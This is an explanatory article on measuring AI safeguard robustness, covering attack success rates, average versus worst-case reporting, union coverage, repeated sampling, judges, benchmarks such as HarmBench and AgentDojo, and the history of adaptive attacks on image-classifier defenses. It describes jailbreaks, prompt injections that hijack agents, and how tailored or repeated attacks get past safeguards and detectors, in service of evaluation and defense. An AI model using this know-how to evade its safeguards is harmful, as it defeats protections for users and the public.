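# Worst-case and average-case reporting of AI safeguard robustness

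## What do safeguard tests measure, and what is an attack success rate?

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, for example with building a weapon or running a fraud. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test safeguards by attacking them, which is called red teaming when the attackers have permission. They usually report the outcome as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Depending on the paper, this is either the share of attack attempts that succeeded or the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

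The percentage depends heavily on who does the attacking. Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and its developers reported an ASR of 2% on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 96% in the same test environment, using a search program that kept revising the attack until it worked. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the 2% can easily mistake it for a measure of how well the model resists determined attackers.

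Developers have no common standard for which kind of number to publish. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three types of safeguards. System safeguards are meant to stop people with access to an AI system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards are meant to keep dangerous people off the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

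Refusal training is the most familiar system safeguard. The developer uses examples and human feedback to train the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's input or the model's output and replaces anything it classifies as unsafe with a standard refusal. The developer can also monitor how people use the model over time, and investigate or close accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions detection systems of this sort alongside training.

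Most tests that produce an ASR send a request and read the answer, so they measure refusal training well. They measure filters only if the tester attacks the whole product rather than the bare model. They mostly miss monitoring, because no one closes the tester's account during the test.

The attacks are of two kinds, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for an input that gets past the safeguards, to obtain something the developer has decided the model should not provide. A jailbreak method that works on most harmful requests in a domain is called a universal jailbreak, though studies set "most" at different levels. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them while working for the user, who is the victim. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually concern content that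 is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections hurt particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. Researchers measure both with attack success rate and face much the same measurement problems.

### One test, step by step

A test begins with a list of things the model should not do, which is harder to compile than it sounds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a large jailbreak study that had used 160 "harmful" requests and reported especially high attack success rates (ASRs) for those about political activities. They judged that one of the ten requests in that category clearly broke the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of all 160 requests had "succeeded" without any attack. A high ASR on such a list may only mean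 that models answer ordinary questions.

The tester then applies an attack to each request. Formally, an attack is a transformation that turns the original request into a new input or changes the settings under which the model runs. Leaving the request unchanged also counts as a transformation, and it gives the baseline for comparing the others.

Next the model answers, with its safeguards switched on. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and help on another. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the maximum answer length testers allowed, which earlier papers had not standardised, changed the ASR by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use.

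A judge, human or automatic, then marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the success rate depends on the judging method. They ran eight attacks against three models on 50 requests and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less widely used language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers then read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

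Errors of a judge don't cancel out. If α is the true share of successes, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models both give way exactly half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. It still reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because its mistakes run in different directions on the two.

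### Attempts and requests

The last step is to turn the marks into a rate, and "ASR" can mean two different rates. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 requests ten times, and the judge counts 25 successes in the 500 attempts. The ASR per attempt is 5%. The ASR per request is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so it depends on how the successes are spread across requests. It is 6% if all 25 came from three requests and 50% if they came from 25 different requests.

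Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading for this reason: it sounds like a share of attacks, while most published figures are shares of requests. Papers also differ in how many tries they allow on each request. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

and Nguyen and colleagues work out that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Real requests are not equally hard and real tries are not always independent, so the formula is only an illustration. But the effect turns up in experiments. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five prompt-injection goals that succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each. After 25 attempts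 the average was 80%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times each, in the original wording and without any jailbreak, and their stricter judge counted a success on half of them.

Comparisons of attack success rates are misleading when the number of tries differs. One 2023 paper reported a rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that it had sampled 392 answers per request for the new method and only one for the rival. With 392 tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The new method may have been better, but the two rates are not enough to establish that.

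### An average over a list, a maximum over a search

A static benchmark is a list of attacks chosen before the test and not changed in response to the safeguard. An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the safeguard and keeps searching for ways past it. The two kinds of test suit different summary figures.

Write S(a) for the share of harmful requests on which attack a succeeds. Let L be the fixed list of attacks, and let F be all the attacks that a stated attacker could find. Then:

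average-case figure = mean of S(a) over every a in L

worst-case figure = maximum of S(a) over every a in F

"Worst" here means worst for the defender, and some papers call the same quantity "best ASR". A related figure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. It describes an attacker who can choose a different attack for each request, so it is never lower than the figure for the best single attack on the same list.

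F can't be interpreted without a description of the attacker's access and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's full internals, those who see only its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does. They deliberately give attackers a large budget of time, money and computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all rather than how many resources it takes to break. They take this approach from computer security and cryptography, where a defense counts as robust only if the strongest attackers, with large resources and knowledge of the design, cannot reliably get around it.

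Testers can't try every attack in F, so they report the success rate of the strongest attacker they tested, which is at most the true maximum. A high rate therefore shows that the safeguard is vulnerable, but a low one may mean either that the safeguard is good or that the testers didn't search thoroughly enough. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an evaluation can do for a defense is fail to prove that it is broken.

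The highest ASR from a fixed list of attacks can be far lower than what attackers achieve by adapting to the model. In CAISI's tests of an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against that model on some of the user tasks and measured them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%.

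The average shows how often known attacks get through, which is useful for checking that an update has not weakened a safeguard against them, while the maximum shows whether a determined person can get through at all. In the competition described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Reporting only that every model could be hijacked would leave out sharp differences in how many successful attacks people found against each.

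### What a benchmark contains: HarmBench and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 appear again and again in this literature, one for jailbreaks and one for prompt injections.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024, is a list of 510 harmful behaviours (400 text, 110 involving an image) with a procedure for testing them. The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. The team drafted them from the usage policies of four AI companies and tried to avoid requests that a search engine could satisfy. One member spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 sampled behaviours, and found answers for half of those from an older list but for none of the HarmBench behaviours that come with a detailed context.

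HarmBench's ASR is a rate per attempt. For each behaviour, an attack method generates a set of inputs, and the ASR is the share of them that elicit the behaviour. The main judge is a language model fine-tuned to classify answers. It counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't run. HarmBench uses this criterion to measure the safeguard separately from the model's competence, so a success isn't necessarily a dangerous answer.

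The first release of HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses and ranked them by average attack success rate (ASR). Several of the methods search for inputs that work on the model under test, so HarmBench was never purely static, but none of them was designed around a particular defense. Researchers still use its set of harmful behaviours, often with their own attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did in their 2025 jailbreak experiments. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends HarmBench for repeated rounds of safety training. *HarmProfile* (2026) lists it among the standard tests of refusal, but objects that such tests record whether a model complied and ignore what it produced.

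*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that can use software tools such as email or a bank account. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack (a messaging service), a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The test cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four environments together had 629. The attacker's text is placed in something the agent reads while doing the user's task. Code then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as judge because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

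AgentDojo's main attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. AgentDojo also reports the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. When it runs several attacks, it sometimes counts a case as a successful attack if any of them succeeds, which is union coverage over cases.

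Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark" and expected others to add adaptive attacks. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoDojo* that papers test most defenses against prompt injection only on the fixed, hand-written attacks that come with such benchmarks, then condense the results into one overall ASR.

The benchmark has kept changing. CAISI fixed errors in the test cases and added attacker goals such as running a malicious program. The US government distributes this version as U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-to-run version for the testing software that UK AISI maintains. The edition that *SecOPD* (2026) uses has 949 cases, and all the added cases are in the workspace environment. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reports that one defense with an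 ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo let through more than four times that share of attacks on AgentDyn.

Papers that test their defenses on AgentDojo may therefore use different attacks. *SecOPD* ran the benchmark's own static attack on all 949 cases. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reported both static and adaptive results, from a static test on 130 cases and separate adaptive attacks on a selection of banking and workspace tasks.

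## How can the same test results give a low average and a high worst case?

Suppose testers run ten attacks on a model, each on the same 100 harmful requests. That makes 1,000 attempts, and 60 of them succeed. The mean ASR is 6%, whichever attacks and requests the 60 successes belong to. The strongest attack's ASR and the union coverage depend on exactly that. Here are three possible patterns:

| Where the 60 successes fall | Mean | Strongest attack | Union coverage |
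|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: one attack succeeds on 60 requests, the other nine on none | 6% | 60% | 60% |
| Case B: each attack succeeds on a different 6 requests | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| Case C: all ten attacks succeed on the same 6 requests | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In case A, anyone who knows the right attack gets help with most of the list, and a developer who blocks that attack solves the whole problem. In case B, every attack looks weak, but a patient person who tries all ten on each request also gets help with 60 of them, and the developer has ten attacks to block. In case C, only six requests are vulnerable, and nothing the testers tried worked on the other 94.

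The mean does set some limits on the other two figures. For m attacks,

mean ≤ strongest attack ≤ union coverage ≤ m × mean

The last step holds because m × mean counts a request once for every attack that succeeds on it, while the union counts it only once. So a reader who knows only that ten attacks averaged 6% can conclude that the union is between 6% and 60%. With 50 attacks and the same mean, the upper limit would be 100%, so it is harder to infer the worst case from the mean when there are more attacks.

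Weak attacks also lower the mean. If the testers in case A add ten attacks that never work, the mean falls to 3%, while the strongest attack and the union both stay at 60%. Adding attacks can raise those two figures but never lower them. However, a developer can keep both low by testing very little.

### An older argument about image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone was testing chatbots. Attackers altered pictures slightly to make the classifier mislabel them, and papers on defenses often listed the error rate under each of several attacks. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an invented example with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. Researchers used tables like this to argue that a defense was strong because it held up against most of the attacks. Goodfellow objected that attackers pick the attack that works, not a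 random one from a long list of mostly ineffective ones.

Goodfellow didn't think that reporting the strongest attack was enough either. If there are n pictures and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different picture, the strongest attack has a success rate of only 1/n. That rate approaches zero as n grows, although every picture has an attack that works on it. This is case B taken to its limit. His remedy, which he called attack bundling, was to choose the strongest attack separately for each picture and then compute the error rate. This literature now calls the result union coverage.

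*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defenses, also recommends scoring each example against its own strongest attack. It says this avoids fruitless claims that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y. It also notes that, in practice, the figure for the strongest single attack is often very close to the figure for all attacks together. If that were also true of jailbreaks, case B would rarely matter and reporting the strongest attack would be enough.

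Goodfellow also stated that a union assumes the attacker can try many attacks on one target and see which worked. A service may close such an attacker's account, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can search on that copy and send only the successful input to the service. An attacker with little time may not be able to try every attack. Like any maximum found by testing, though, a union is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

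### How large the gap is for jailbreaks

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured the gap for two jailbreak methods. Most such methods have settings, for example how many rounds of conversation they use, and papers usually publish the ASR for one setting or a handful. Maple and colleagues want authors to publish two more figures. One is union coverage over all the settings they tested. The other is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

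VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means every setting did equally well, so the published figure is typical of the method, while a VSM near 1 means the published figure is an extreme.

The invented cases show why a reader needs both. In case A the VSM is (60 − 6) / 60 = 0.9, which clearly shows that the headline is untypical. In case B it is 0 because all ten attacks have the same ASR, even though the union is ten times the headline. The VSM also depends on how many settings the testers included. If only one of m settings works at all, the VSM equals 1 − 1/m, so it rises as the testers add settings that don't work.

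Maple and colleagues tested two methods on the same 100 requests from HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the results. The first, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewording a request based on the target's answers. They ran it with three instruction templates for the second model and with one, two or three rounds of rewording, for nine settings in total. The second, bijection learning, disguises the request in a code, and they ran it with 36 settings.

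| Attack and target model | Settings | Mean ASR | Best ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.94% | 81% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.08% | 52% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.69% | 17% | 0.842 | 43% |

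In the PAIR rows, the mean covers all nine settings, while the union covers only the three templates at three rounds. Much of the gap between 39.7% and 69% on Mistral-7B comes from the number of rounds, since the templates averaged 20% after one round, 40% after two and 59% after three. At three rounds, the mean is 59%, the best template has 69% and the union is 88%. The VSM for those three settings is only about 0.14. The best template is still 19 points below the union, so for these jailbreaks the strongest single attack fell well short of the combined figure.

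The Llama-3.1-8B row is more striking. The mean failure rate is below 3% and the best setting's rate is 17%, but 43 of the 100 requests got through under at least one setting. Of the 36 settings, 24 never succeeded. Leaving those out triples the mean to about 8% but doesn't change the best result or the total of 43. One parameter of the code splits the other 12 settings into two groups of six. One group got 16 requests through and the other 31, with only four in common, so the combined result looks much like case B.

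I read the table as good evidence that the gap exists and can be large, but as weak evidence about its size in any current product. The three targets are small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the oldest from 2023. Maple and colleagues left out commercial frontier models because testing every setting on them would have cost too much. With 100 requests, each percentage point is a single request. A union also includes every false alarm the judge raises on any run.

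There is another problem, which is that three templates are also three tries. Each setting ran once on each request, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having another go. If the three PAIR templates had succeeded independently of one another on Mistral-7B, and no request had been harder than any other, the union would have been

1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31) ≈ 93%

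The observed 88% is a little lower, as one would expect if the templates were just three more chances and some requests were harder than others. Running the best template three times might have done just as well.

Even the union may understate an adaptive attacker's success rate, because Maple and colleagues fixed their settings in advance. PAIR does react to the target's answers within a conversation, but nobody designed new attacks after studying the 57 requests on which every attack on Llama-3.1-8B had failed. A determined attacker who could use these settings and also invent others would therefore succeed on at least 43% of requests.

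### What repetition adds

Average success rates for single attempts also don't show the effect of repetition. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt at any request, and the attempts are independent, it would be expected to succeed at least once on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts on each.

Now suppose instead that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. The ASR on a single attempt is again 1%, and after 100 attempts, or a million, it is still 1%. There are many patterns between these extremes:

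| Pattern behind a 1% single-attempt ASR | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the others none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always gets through, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If request i has chance p(i) of getting past the safeguard on each attempt, the share of requests that get through within K attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − p(i))^K over all requests. People often put the average chance into the formula instead, which gives the highest value compatible with that average and is exact only if all requests are equally easy. Testers can't tell which row of the table applies if they try each request only once. They have to repeat each request and record its results separately.

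The single-attempt average is the right figure for estimating the chance that at least one of many users gets help when each tries once. If 100 people each pick a request at random and try it once, that chance is 63% in every row of the table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this kind of quantity aggregate risk, and distinguishes it from the risk of the single worst query and from the share of queries that regularly produce the bad behavior. Aggregate risk can be substantial even when the other two are low, because tiny chances add up over many users. But the average is of little use for predicting whether someone who keeps asking for help with one particular thing will get it, because that depends on the chance for that request.

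Chouldechova and colleagues found that the chance of success on individual requests can change a great deal while the average stays about the same. They put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and collected 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings for the randomness of the model's word choice. The ASR on a single try stayed near 20% except at the very highest randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for them. A developer who checked only the single-try average would have concluded that the setting made little difference.

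They also took the 160 requests from the jailbreak study they had re-examined, which compared 17 methods, and sent each one unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison isn't a fair one, because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Still, it suggests that some of the success credited to jailbreak methods comes from trying many times.

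*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a single-author preprint, examines how the instability is spread over requests. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times on each model. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got different labels on different runs, and the rest got the same label all 20 times.

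Qwen 3 8B had the best average, refusing in 92.5% of answers, but it also had the largest share of requests with changing labels, 27.7%. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, and had the smallest share, 18.4%. Instability also varied by subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's stricter criterion (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreeing), while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

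Some of these changes come from the labelling model rather than the model under test. Also, 20 refusals don't prove that the model will always refuse a request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will fail 20 times in a row about 82% of the time, so some of Larsen's stable requests may belong in the first row of the table above.

Finding such small chances takes many more tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran each of 159 HarmBench requests 10,000 times for every combination of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here a and b. The average chance on one try is a / (a + b). For large K, the share of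 requests reached within K tries is approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × K^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter a sets the pace. Each time the attacker makes ten times as many tries, the share of requests still holding out shrinks by a factor of 10^(−a).

This explains a reversal in their data. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model did better on a single try than one that only makes random small changes to the text, with fitted averages of roughly 27% and 15%. By 15 tries the random attack had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries the random attack had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack has a = 0.16, so after each tenfold increase in tries, about 69% of the requests it had not yet succeeded on remain. The random attack has a = 0.37,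 and only about 43% remain. Both of the trained attack's parameters are below 1, which means it succeeds almost every time on some requests and almost never on others. Its average therefore starts high and then grows slowly.

The same data show how far off the simple formula can be. On Llama-3.1-8B, the random attack had a fitted average success rate of about 5% on one try. If all requests had been equally easy, it would have succeeded on 95% of them within about 55 tries, but it took 484. After 1,000 tries it had succeeded on nearly 98%. So a safeguard that stopped about 19 in 20 first attempts failed on almost every request when the attacker kept trying.

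The beta curve assumes that every request can eventually be broken. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. In their 12 combinations, the attacks broke between 72% and 100% of the requests within 1,000 tries, so the unbreakable share on these two models was at most 28% for any of the attacks. None of the combinations showed the pattern in the bottom row of the table, where the rate never grows. However, neither model is at the frontier, and the experiment did not include monitoring for accounts that send the same request a thousand times.

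Testers don't have to run all those tries. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual method was off by 12 points because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. The beta curve passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Where it fitted badly, the data often had too many requests with success chances close to 0 or 1.

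### What goes into the average

Even without repetition, two people can compute different averages from the same experiment. Nguyen and colleagues give the overall mean for their eight attacks and three small models under each of three judges. They then compute it again with the unmodified requests added as a ninth row, a baseline that many papers include in their tables.

| Judge | Mean of the eight attacks | Mean with unmodified requests added | Strongest attack |
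|---|---|---|---|
| Counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase | 68.3% | 62.1% | 96.0% (translation) |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 20.0% | 17.9% | 62.7% (translation) |
| Language model grading how specific and convincing the answer is | 26.8% | 24.7% | 52.7% (persuasion) |

Adding the baseline lowers the mean by two to six points, because models usually refuse a plain harmful request. This is the same dilution as in the invented example, with one weak row instead of ten. Adding the baseline doesn't change the right-hand column. Changing the judge shifts the mean by up to 48 points. It also changes the strongest attack's result, and even which attack is strongest, so reporting the worst case doesn't protect against a bad judge.

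The means in the table also pool three very different models. Under the language-model judge, the eight attacks average 10% on Llama 2, 23% on Qwen3-8B and 47% on Vicuna, an older open model, so the overall mean of 26.8% does not describe any of them. The strongest attack has an ASR of 30% on Llama 2, 50% on Qwen3-8B and 100% on Vicuna. The persuasion attack that succeeded on every request against Vicuna succeeded on only 22% against Llama 2.

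The number of tries matters too. One attack, which keeps rewording the request, could collect up to 25 answers per request, while another, which wraps the request in a story, got one. On Vicuna, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64% and the story attack 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five answers, which also cut the rewording attack from five lines of search to one. The story attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. Using these results instead of the old ones changes the average over the eight attacks on Vicuna only from 47.3% to 45.5%, even though the two attacks have swapped places.

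## Why does a fixed set of attacks understate a determined attacker?

The mean, the best attack and the union all summarise attacks that the testers had before the test began. A determined attacker can use those and make new ones, which are more likely to work, partly because developers have usually seen the attacks in the fixed set.

### Old attacks, and defenses fitted to them

Nasr and colleagues observe that researchers now commonly test defenses on fixed sets of prompts that worked against earlier models when the prompts first appeared. Developers read about these attacks too and can train on them. One defense Nasr and colleagues examined is a standing instruction to the model, which the defense's developers optimised until earlier attacks stopped working. Three others are small classifiers trained to detect attacks using a mix of ordinary text and known attacks. If the test then uses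 similar attacks, a low ASR mostly confirms that the training worked.

A defense can also learn to recognise the listed attacks by a feature unrelated to what makes them harmful. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found an example among programs meant to detect pictures that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. One detector did well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the border pixels of a real digit are nearly always exactly zero and the known attacks left small non-zero values there. To evade the detector, an attacker could leave the border unchanged. On colour photographs, which have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner saw no difference between altered and normal pictures that the detector could use.

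In most of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to known cases is still of some use, since many future cases will resemble them. Nasr and colleagues argue that security is different because attackers keep producing cases unlike the known ones. They add that defenses supported mainly by a near-zero ASR on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. For example, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that a jailbreak detector with a published ASR of 0% in some settings let through up to 53.4% of attacks tailored to it.

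### Searching, and choosing second

Even a list of new attacks is only a sample. Suppose testers draw 100 attacks at random from all those a certain attacker might try, and all 100 fail. If 3% of the possible attacks worked, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the testers can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, an attacker drawing at random from the same collection would need about 33 tries on average to find an attack that works.

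Real attackers do better than they would by choosing attacks at random because they learn from failures. They try some variations, see which came closest, and base the next round on those. The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues use work this way. In a fixed set, no attack depends on the results of earlier ones.

Attackers also benefit from acting after the defense is set. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Suppose a developer can completely block any two of three attack styles, and the third always works. An attacker who knows which two are blocked can use the third and succeed every time.

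| Who knows what when choosing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The developer knows which style the attacker will use | 0% |
| Neither knows the other's choice, and both choose at random | 33% |
| The attacker knows which styles the developer has blocked | 100% |

A static benchmark is like the top row, since the developer can look up the attacks before building the defense. But after release, the developer has committed to a design, and attackers can study it for as long as it stays in use. If the developer changes the defense in response to an adaptive attack, that attack joins the set the developer already knows. Athalye and colleagues therefore say that testers must attack the new version again, knowing what changed. They compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that machine-learning researchers hold back until a model is finished.

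### Kerckhoffs' principle

Security researchers assume that the attacker chooses an attack after the defense is fixed. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Under this principle, developers shouldn't rely on keeping a design secret, even though some attackers won't know it, because designs leak or people work them out, and replacing a design is much harder than replacing a key.

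Safeguards on AI models have no obvious equivalent of the key. The closest thing in the image work is randomness, where the defense alters each picture unpredictably. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how such a defense makes its random choices, but not which values it will draw. The paper presenting one of these defenses had called the attacker's ignorance of those values "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues optimized their attack over many possible draws at once and succeeded on every picture they tried against the strongest version of that defense.

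A real attacker often knows less than this. Carlini and Wagner tested whether that matters by splitting the training data in half, building a detector from one half, and attacking a copy trained on the other half. The altered pictures fooled the original detector 98% of the time, the same rate as against a classifier with no detector, and needed only 4% more distortion. Hiding the exact parameters therefore gave this detector very little protection, though the attacker still knew what kind of detector it was and how its developers had trained it.

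A defense should be judged by its strongest attacker because, as Athalye and colleagues explain, an attacker needs only one way past it, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They also consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing power artificially, and they don't count a defense as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't count a defense as robust if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day. They allow a defense to rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, provided that amount is beyond what current technology can deliver. This standard is strict for a safeguard that only has to discourage casual misuse, but it fits a claim that the safeguard will stop determined attackers.

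### Four rounds with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem between 2017 and 2020. Their papers set a limit in advance on how much an attacker may change each picture. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a higher score is better for the defender.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They began with an attack that was stronger than most of those papers had used but was not adapted to the detectors, and six of the ten were much less effective against it than researchers had believed. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best copy they could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and also flagged 28% of normal pictures. They then designed an attack for each detector and found that five detectors added no robustness, three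 added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags any picture on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered by the first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to it. They traced the failure to the quantity that the attack was maximising, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack had to change the pictures more, and they consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not break completely. But if they had stopped after one attempt, they would have published a much more flattering result for it.

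Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, presented at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. Seven of the nine defenses worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding random steps or steps that have no gradient. This stopped the standard attacks but left the classifiers' weaknesses in place. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate a usable gradient, and with these they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. One defense's developers had dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for many more of the defense's random choices, as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and the classifier's accuracy fell from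 32.8% to 0.0%.

The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered pictures. Their developers had tested them with strong attacks and made modest claims. In the summary by Athalye and colleagues, the better of the two kept an accuracy of 47%. Adversarial training helps only if the training attack is strong. One of the broken defenses was trained on a weak attack that its developers had designed themselves. It kept 80% accuracy against that attack, but only 30% against the one Athalye and colleagues built. Adversarial training without that defense's extra component gave about 50%.

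In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose, though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They estimate that the share of new defenses whose papers included such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many papers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

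The thirteen-out-of-thirteen result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas and left out ones they expected to fail in the same way as another. However, they chose the thirteen before they knew the results and reported on all of them. Their study does show that calling a test "adaptive" guarantees little, because the test is only as good as the effort put into it.

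### A standard attack for images

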